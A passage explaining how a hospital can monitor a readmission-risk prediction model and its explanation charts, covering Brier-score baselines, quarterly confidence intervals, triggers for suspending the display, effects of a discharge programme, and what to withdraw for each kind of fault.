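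A hospital can't monitor a model by its Brier score alone, because the score also changes with the readmission rate. Suppose the rate falls from 20% to 15%. Predicting the new rate for everyone would score 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. If the rival's score falls from 0.151 to 0.130, the rival appears to have improved, but it now does worse than this constant prediction.

The hospital should instead compare the model's predictions for recent patients with a constant prediction equal to those patients' actual readmission rate. It should also run a regression and another good model in the background, and check whether either starts to predict clearly better.

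With 1,500 discharges in a quarter, the 95% confidence interval for the rival's advantage over the constant prediction would be about ±0.004. Its original advantage was 0.009. The hospital could withdraw the display whenever the interval includes zero. This would happen in less than 1% of quarters if the rival kept its full advantage, and in only about 40% if it lost half, so the hospital should also look at the trend over several quarters.

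The outcomes take 30 days to arrive, and some faults need a faster response. The hospital should suspend the display if someone reassigns a ward code, a laboratory changes its measurements, or an important input suddenly goes missing for many patients. The display can resume once developers have checked the effect on predictions and explanations. Whenever they retrain or recalibrate the model, they must also recompute the charts.

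If a discharge programme prevents readmissions among patients with high predicted risk, an accurate model can appear to overestimate their risk. The hospital should record who received the programme and, where ethical, compare similar patients who did and did not receive it. Otherwise, it may withdraw a useful model or retrain it to classify the patients who benefited as low-risk.

What to withdraw depends on the fault. If the predictions fail, the hospital should withdraw both the predicted risk and the chart. If only the explanation software fails, or clinicians follow more wrong advice when they see the chart, the hospital can remove the chart and keep showing the risk. If the predictions fail only for dialysis patients, it can switch off both for that group. Developers should always keep access to the charts, which may help them find the fault.
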